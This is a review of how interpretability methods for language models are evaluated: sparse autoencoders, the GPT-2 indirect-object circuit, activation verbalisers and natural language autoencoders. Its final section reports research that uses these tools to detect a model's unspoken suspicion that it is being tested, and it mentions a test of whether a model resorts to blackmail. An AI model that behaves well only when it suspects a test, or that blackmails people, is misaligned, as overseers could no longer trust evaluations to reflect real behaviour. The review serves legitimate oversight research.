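The frozen baselines randomise the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In other variants, they kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) or used the model as it was before training. They then trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version.

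For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features and then judged whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated each feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so the network could not identify repeated tokens.

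The descriptions of the random models' features may have been correct. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "papers" wherever it appears, and a language model can easily describe that feature. The score correctly measures whether the description fits, but not whether the model being explained learned anything.

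Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they mostly responded to one or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions. The average score doesn't show this difference because an accurate description of a single word counts as much as an accurate description of an abstract idea.

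In the smallest Pythia models, however, features from the random versions scored noticeably lower than those from the trained versions. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones. In a chess study they cite, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

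### AxBench and simpler methods

An autoencoder that beats a random baseline may still not be the best tool for a job. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting whether a text contains a concept and at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. The comparison used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from published descriptions of autoencoder features.

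Many of the rival methods learned from 144 example texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. The simplest, difference in means, averages the activations for each half and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers can use the resulting direction to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it.

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

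| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |

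Much of the autoencoders' weakness in detection seems to come from the published descriptions of their features. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts instead of the descriptions to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference in means. So the autoencoders often did contain a suitable feature. But anyone who has the labelled texts can use difference in means, and counting words did about as well as the chosen feature. A language model wrote the texts after being told to include the concept, so they may contain more obvious keywords than ordinary writing.

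Choosing a better feature for detection did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated autoencoders at steering because it relied on poor descriptions. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had put on their posts, and kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though prompting still did better.

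This is good evidence that some features have the effects their labels suggest, but it is not a fair comparison with LoRA. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags, which may be easier. Prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the tags, possibly because the labels were simpler. In addition, AxBench sampled its concepts from a published list, whereas this test kept only the matches that looked most promising. The result therefore applies to well-chosen features, not to the average one.

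Wang and colleagues also chose which features to steer with by ranking them on how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores were 53% higher on average than with the best earlier selection method. Among the features chosen this way, the weak link between interpretability and steering disappeared, so a clear description did not help identify the best ones.

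### Where autoencoders have helped

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical success. A project called Sieve trained autoencoders on computer code and used features related to regular expressions, a notation for matching patterns in text, to change how a model wrote programs. Wu and colleagues, citing what appears to be the same work, report that no competing method gave more control over the model without doing more damage to its other abilities. However, this is only one task, and Lee and colleagues also cite a case where a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to web text.

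The better argument for autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Difference in means, probes and prompts all require someone to name the concept first, whereas an autoencoder trains on unlabelled activations. Early autoencoders learned features for DNA sequences and legal language, and some audits of language models have used autoencoders to search for problems that nobody had specified in advance. TopK's 99.9% recovery in the simpler synthetic test shows that an autoencoder can find true features without labels, at least under favourable conditions.

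AxBench, probing and causal editing do not test this use, because they all begin with a list of concepts. A direct test would give two groups of researchers the same model with a hidden flaw, and compare how often each group finds it. One group would have a fully trained autoencoder and the other a frozen one. A third group with only prompts and example texts would show whether either autoencoder helps researchers find the flaw.

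## A circuit in GPT-2: an explanation tested on one kind of sentence

Descriptions of neurons and features cover one part of a model at a time. A circuit is a more ambitious explanation because it covers a small set of parts, and the connections between them, that supposedly carry out a particular task together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the most studied circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They looked for the parts of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, in this case "Mary".

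The circuit consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes every position separately.

### The sentences and the score

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates. One produces sentences like "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ring to", where the answer is "Tom". A program filled in the names at random from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of common words. Each template had two versions, with the repeated name either first or second in the opening clause.

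The score is the difference between two logits, the numbers a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2's average logit difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

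Filling the 15 templates at random makes this a very precise average for those templates. But Wang and colleagues wrote the templates themselves instead of sampling sentences from ordinary text. The effective sample for a claim about how GPT-2 handles indirect objects in English is therefore closer to 15 than to 100,000.

### The proposed steps

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference changed. They began with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on backwards. They propose that the circuit works in three steps:

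1. **Duplicate Token Heads** detect at the second "John" that this name has appeared before. Two other types of head detect the repetition by a different route.
2. **S-Inhibition Heads** (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. **Name Mover Heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

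Wang and colleagues also tested these roles without removing heads. In one test, they took the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from a sentence in which the two people had swapped roles and inserted them while the model processed the original sentence. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit.

Some heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer. The model is also surprisingly redundant. Removing all three Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads.

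### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues then removed everything outside the circuit and measured what was left. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but erases which name it should be.

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) the average with only the circuit C intact. C∖K is the circuit without a set of parts K.

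- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should still match after losing the same parts.
- **Minimality:** for every part v, there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In other words, each part should matter, at least once certain others are gone. Every part had an effect of at least 1% of 3.56.

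Completeness is the hardest to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst K, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. Random sampling shows how the circuit typically behaves, but testing a claim about every subset also requires searching for exceptions.

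If faithfulness had been the only test, a worse circuit would have scored better. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But it did much worse on completeness when K was a random set or a whole class of heads.

All these tests left the MLPs running. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% is therefore the score of the 26 heads and the MLPs together.

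Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence, because the explanation predicted behaviour on sentences that weren't used to find it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

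### How the method of removal changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test on the same circuit with small changes to the method:

| Change to the test | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
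| Remove parts at every word position instead of only the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average | Higher |
| Put the repeated name first in the opening clause instead of second | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections, so Miller and colleagues think the best test of the hypothesis is to remove connections at specific positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

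An invented example shows why the last change matters. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98%. Scored separately, the sentences give 75% and 1,000%, an average of 538%. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps a few extreme sentences from dominating the score, but it hides how much the sentences differ. For the real circuit, the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points.

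The method of removal also determines what task the circuit has to do. Setting a head's output to zero erases the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must compute that as well as which name it should be. Replacing the output with its average keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Either test can be appropriate, but an author should say which one the claim requires.

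Miller and colleagues show the consequences on tiny models compiled from a known program. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because the reference circuit included a connection that matters only when it is set to zero, whereas the methods replaced values with those from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit using the same kind of replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

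### Comparisons with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
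- **Minimality.** Removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. The only circuits that passed all three were two that researchers had built into a model by hand. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the earlier minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads instead of connections and chose a different K for each head to bring out its effect.

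The circuit did far better when compared with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. It is therefore far from an arbitrary selection of parts, even though it is neither complete nor minimal.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they find no difference, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. They also found that removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when they used replacement values from altered sentences, but not when they used zeros. Damage after removal is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality on its own. According to Joshi and colleagues' guide to matching claims with evidence, such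 a result supports at most an effect on the prompts tested, not a unique location for the behaviour.

### Running the search again on new data

If a circuit is a property of the model, a search on slightly different data should find nearly the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using automatic methods. These methods estimate the importance of each connection on many inputs, average the estimates and keep the most important connections. The tests covered indirect-object sentences and two other grammatical or numerical tasks, on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

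They made 100 new datasets by drawing inputs from the original one with replacement, so some inputs appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the search on each dataset and compared every pair of resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which is about the score of two 25-connection circuits that share 18 connections (18/32).

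Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly on GPT-2 small, the only model where this was feasible for them, and a connection's effect still typically varied between inputs by about half its average. The usual fast approximation made the relative variation more than twice as large.

The circuit also depended on the settings. On indirect-object sentences in one Llama model, a nine-connection circuit found with one method shared only one connection with the typical six-connection circuit. But that six-connection circuit explained the model poorly, giving a different answer from it on 69% of inputs. Across the resampled datasets, circuits disagreed with the model on an average of 44% of inputs. The instability of such poor circuits is weak evidence about how stable a good one would be, and Méloux and colleagues did not test the circuit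 that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

### Heads that matter but do not transfer

A name such as "Name Mover Head" claims that a part has a role, not only that the task fails without it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested claims of this kind on attention heads in three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, comparisons and calculations with dates and times. For each head or set of heads, he distinguishes four findings:

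1. Removing it damages the task.
2. A simple classifier can read task information from its activation.
3. Restoring its original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Moving its activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's operation there.

In one case, a head in the model Qwen met the first three conditions on time calculations. Restoring its activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But Quirke's next test showed that the head carried general information about the prompt, not the operation. When Quirke moved its activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them, the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.21. It rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the first rise was not evidence that the activation had transferred "add".

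None of the heads that Quirke put through the full transfer test passed it. The test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task and fixed templates. His method detected a known transferable state when the new prompt did not specify the operation, but the same state could not override an explicit instruction. A transfer might therefore fail because the instruction is hard to override, even if a transferable state exists.

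Quirke did not test the GPT-2 circuit, so these results are not evidence against it. Wang and colleagues ran a kind of transfer test when they swapped the S-Inhibition outputs, and it worked. But the swap moved information between sentences from the same templates, so it doesn't show that those heads play the same role in other kinds of sentence.

### Why testing less leaves more explanations standing

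*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to describe such problems. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the real one, such as "What is the output if this head is off?" A researcher has to choose three things:

- a **query distribution** μ, which says which questions matter and how much;
- a **class of admissible explanations** E, such as all possible circuits;
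- an **error measure** D, which says how far an explanation's answer is from the model's.

The best explanation is the one in E with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the model's answer to q, explanation e's answer to q)

If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the evidence cannot decide between them. The paper illustrates this with the toy model described earlier, where A and B both copy the input and the output is on if either is. An explanation consists of the parts to keep, and anything outside it stays off. The table shows the output that each explanation predicts for three questions:

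| Explanation | Input on | Input off, A forced on | Input off, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | On | On | On |
| Neither part | Off | Off | Off |
| A only | On | On | Off |
| B only | On | Off | On |
| A and B | On | On | On |

The first question rules out only the empty explanation. The second also rules out "B only", and the third rules out "A only", so a researcher who asks only the first question can't rule out either of these wrong explanations.

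An explanation that correctly answers every question in a large set also correctly answers every question in any subset. Removing questions therefore never rules out a perfect explanation, but it may leave imperfect ones that the full set would have ruled out. The same reasoning applies to inputs. Any circuit that matched GPT-2 on all English sentences would match it on the 15 templates, but many circuits could match it on the templates and fail on other sentences.

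Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, because "A only" and "B only" are equally simple, and both are simpler than the correct answer. GPT-2's backup heads show that real models contain this kind of redundancy. Researchers using different methods can also reach incompatible explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison.

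### Random networks and a recommended workflow

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also demonstrates a simpler kind of false discovery with an untrained BERT model. The paper takes the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and correlates the main patterns in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than guessing.

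The authors deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. Among 1,000 unrelated quantities, about 50 will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00005 in this example, and the authors don't expect their weak correlations to remain significant after it. The probe's score needs a different check, the comparison with randomised copies of BERT described earlier.

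A trained model can pass such a comparison. In another of the paper's experiments, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Although the input representations of the place names already explained about 45% of the variance, the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those of 100 versions with randomised layers.

The recommended workflow has six steps:

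1. Specify the behaviour and inputs, the questions, the admissible explanations and the error measure.
2. Report how much error remains for the best explanation.
3. Determine whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If it doesn't, report the whole set that fits.
4. Estimate the uncertainty, for example by resampling the data or varying the settings.
5. Compare the result with null baselines, such as randomised weights or shuffled labels.
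6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

This need not cost much. Many null baselines require no retraining, and researchers can resample activations they have already stored.

The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. Some people hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and so has a single true explanation, but researchers would still need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. Others hold that an explanation only has to be useful, but a test of usefulness can also give a false positive if it has no baseline.

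The paper acknowledges two difficulties that the framework does not resolve. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, although readers can see the choice if the researchers report it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways, so the third step may be impossible to complete for a circuit like the one in GPT-2. The most a researcher can do there is search for rival explanations and report the ones that survive.

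### Reporting how often the method worked

Lan and colleagues list reporting negative cases as one remedy for cherry-picking. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies of one of Anthropic's Claude models, provides a useful example. The studies use attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to the model's output on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues state that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

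Without that figure, a reader who saw a series of successful graphs might expect the method to work on the next prompt too, when the chance is closer to one in four. The rate depends on the researchers' own judgement of what is satisfying, and it measures insight, not faithfulness. It would be more informative with the number of prompts and the rule for selecting them. If the quarter were 10 prompts out of 40 drawn at random, the Wilson interval would run from 14% to 40%. With 100 out of 400, it would run from 21% to 29%.

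## Natural-language descriptions of a model's activations

Interpreting circuits and attribution graphs takes a trained researcher. In activation verbalisation, a second language model (the verbaliser) describes an activation from the model under study (the target) in ordinary English. Anyone can read the result, but a language model can write fluent text about almost anything. A correct description might reflect the target's own processing, just the input text, much of which is still encoded in the activation, or facts the verbaliser learned in its own training.

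### A baseline that saw only the input text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods on questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate them. The answer to each question is a fact about something in the text, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a language model while it completes a prompt. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a language model to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations from every input token.

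As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser reveals anything about the target model beyond the text it was processing. With Llama 3, LIT did beat the baseline on both kinds of question about athletes, but did worse than the baseline on questions about where foods come from.

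Li and colleagues also checked whether activations contain enough of the text for a verbaliser to work this way. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. Llama 3 averaged 0.64 on the same questions, level with LIT. When they reconstructed the text from a single token's activation, the method matched Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks.

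In another experiment, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and so on, and trained only the target on their biographies. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the attributes suited the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. When both names and attributes were made-up words, both methods scored zero on everything, although the target had learned the facts.

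They then reversed the arrangement and trained only the verbaliser on the made-up people. A faithful description of the target should not have contained these people's attributes, but LIT gave the "right" one 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these could be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. The zero scores are also hard to interpret, because the activations may have contained little to read. In a similar test, a linear probe recovered the attributes only 18% to 38% of the time. Still, the reversed test is good evidence that a verbaliser's description of a target can include information from the verbaliser's own training.

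Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and did not test the newer method that Anthropic published in May 2026. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with activation oracles, which are verbalisers that answer questions. It reports that they are hard to evaluate because their answers may come from reconstructed text.

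### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's method needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call it a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is English text. It has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the target:

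- **The verbaliser** receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
- **The reconstructor** receives only the explanation, and outputs an activation.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbaliser's explanation of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. The fraction of variance explained compares L with the error from always predicting the average activation.

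The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into nonsense while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which both parts of the NLA train on pairs of real activations and descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. To write each description, Claude reads the beginning of a text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style. The NLA explains 30% to 40% of the variance after the warm start alone, and 60% to 80% after the full training.

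The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating guesses another model made from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation truthfully. Suppose the explanation of an activation is that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may let the reconstructor find the right activation. If so, a false account of what the model is deciding could score just as well as the true one.

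Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, cite an outside experiment that bears directly on this. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write only false descriptions. They then had a language model judge what share of each NLA's claims were true of the input text:

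| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Claims true before reinforcement learning | Claims true after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

An NLA whose claims were 99.3% false (labelled "implausible" in the experiment) reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA. More than 90% of the ordinary NLA's claims were also false, and it became less accurate as its reconstructions improved. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that good reconstruction is evidence of true explanations, but it doesn't show that a bad warm start makes an otherwise accurate NLA inaccurate.

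A few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final passage of each description, which covers the last word, still explained 0.67 of the variance. Training does remove some useless content. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without improving the reconstruction.

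The experiment covered one small model and used 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's standard settings for that model. Its error rates don't carry over to larger NLAs. The experimenters note that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explains less of the variance (0.61) but is much more accurate: 64% of its claims about a text's theme are right, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about other details.

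Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled out the possibility that reconstruction succeeds because of a hidden code in the explanations' exact wording. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. The reconstructor therefore relies mainly on the meaning of the text. These tests don't show whether the explanations are true, because a paraphrase preserves any false claims.

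### Recovering known facts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers, such as whether an explanation reveals a user's occupation when the context implies it. Scores improved during training on all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one test for Opus 4.6). The researchers point out that a language model given the full input, as in Li and colleagues' baseline, would probably do well on all five. The tests are therefore useful for comparing NLAs with each other, but not for showing that NLAs reveal more than the text does.

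Lek and colleagues measured usefulness and accuracy separately on four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet more than 75% of the claims in the explanations had no support in the text. For example, the explanation of a sentence about a performer's real name correctly conveyed the topic but gave three wrong names.

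Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate. Lek and colleagues then changed the reward so that explanations had to help remove noise from an activation, instead of only predicting it. The share of unsupported claims dropped from 78–84% to 61–73%, and the explanations were about as useful as before. These shares may overstate the errors, because a claim about the model's internal state can be true even when the text doesn't support it.

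Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to broad themes than to details, and they give more weight to claims that recur in the explanations of several nearby tokens. They found that recurring claims were more often true, but they tested this only on claims about the text and warn that the results may not hold for claims about the model's thinking.

Some newer tests check whether explanations contain information that the input text does not state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The verbalisers were trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the secret. Across 12 fine-tuned models, the explanations contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez,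 Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also recovers the secret for most of its fine-tuned models, by describing the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. This is good evidence that NLAs can convey information specific to the target model, although training a model to keep one word secret may make that word unusually easy to find.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) runs the text-only baseline on subtler information. Qwen3-8B was asked to infer a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose or a writer's native language, either from the text or from NLA explanations of its own activations. It did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. The NLA brought out information that Qwen3-8B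 had processed but could not report when asked, which is a narrower achievement than revealing information that no reader could find in the text.

### Chosen cases and edited explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose several case studies to show what NLA explanations look like, so readers can't use those cases to estimate how often the method works.

The most persuasive case involves early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt suggested it. The team suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers had not. They later found such data, which confirms the hypothesis independently of the NLA.

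The team also analysed five transcripts in which the model switched into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations named the right language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Because all five transcripts contained a switch, estimating the rate of false alarms would also require conversations in which the model answered in English throughout.

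Steering provides a more direct test. When Opus 4.6 continues a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentions "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes to related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the original activation:

h → h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

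The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", but steering produced the intended rhyme only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and the resulting direction made odd answers more common than a random direction did. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public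 interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the model may respond to the inserted direction as it would to a new instruction. In that case, the experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the original explanation described a belief.

Random directions are also a weak null baseline, because they don't resemble anything the reconstructor would produce. Bazzani and Mossing mention an outside test of NLAs on competition mathematics that includes a better baseline. The testers picked 65 wrong answers from the open model Gemma for which the explanation seemed to reveal a mistake. They edited the mistake out of each explanation and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original versions. This corrected 11 of the answers, while steering with the difference from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10.

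### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not express. They drew 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model check whether any explanation referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the whole transcript as "aware".

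They could not observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect it:

- **Tests against real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. The measured rate of awareness was generally higher on the evaluations.
- **Steering.** They added a direction computed from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. Awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and fell when they subtracted the direction.
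- **Realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. Awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

The results all agree, including those from evaluations where the model rarely or never mentioned a test. But Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation that tracked only benchmark formatting or artificial wording would respond in the same way to these changes. The experiments support the claim that the measure tracks something that distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show that it is a belief. A useful control, suggested by Li and colleagues' baseline, would be to have another model read only the transcripts and identify which look like tests. If it flagged the same transcripts, the explanations might be describing the text's appearance instead of the model's suspicion.

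Random sampling of tokens gave a misleading result on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. Measured awareness of being tested was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly said it suspected a test. Responses were thousands of tokens long, and the statement took up only a small part of them. If a response has 4,000 tokens and the statement takes up 40 of them, a random sample of 50 misses it entirely about 60% of the time. Sampling accounts for only part of the gap, because even tokens next to the statement had explanations that didn't mention a test. It would be better to add some tokens from passages where the model discusses the situation, and to report their results separately from those for the random tokens.

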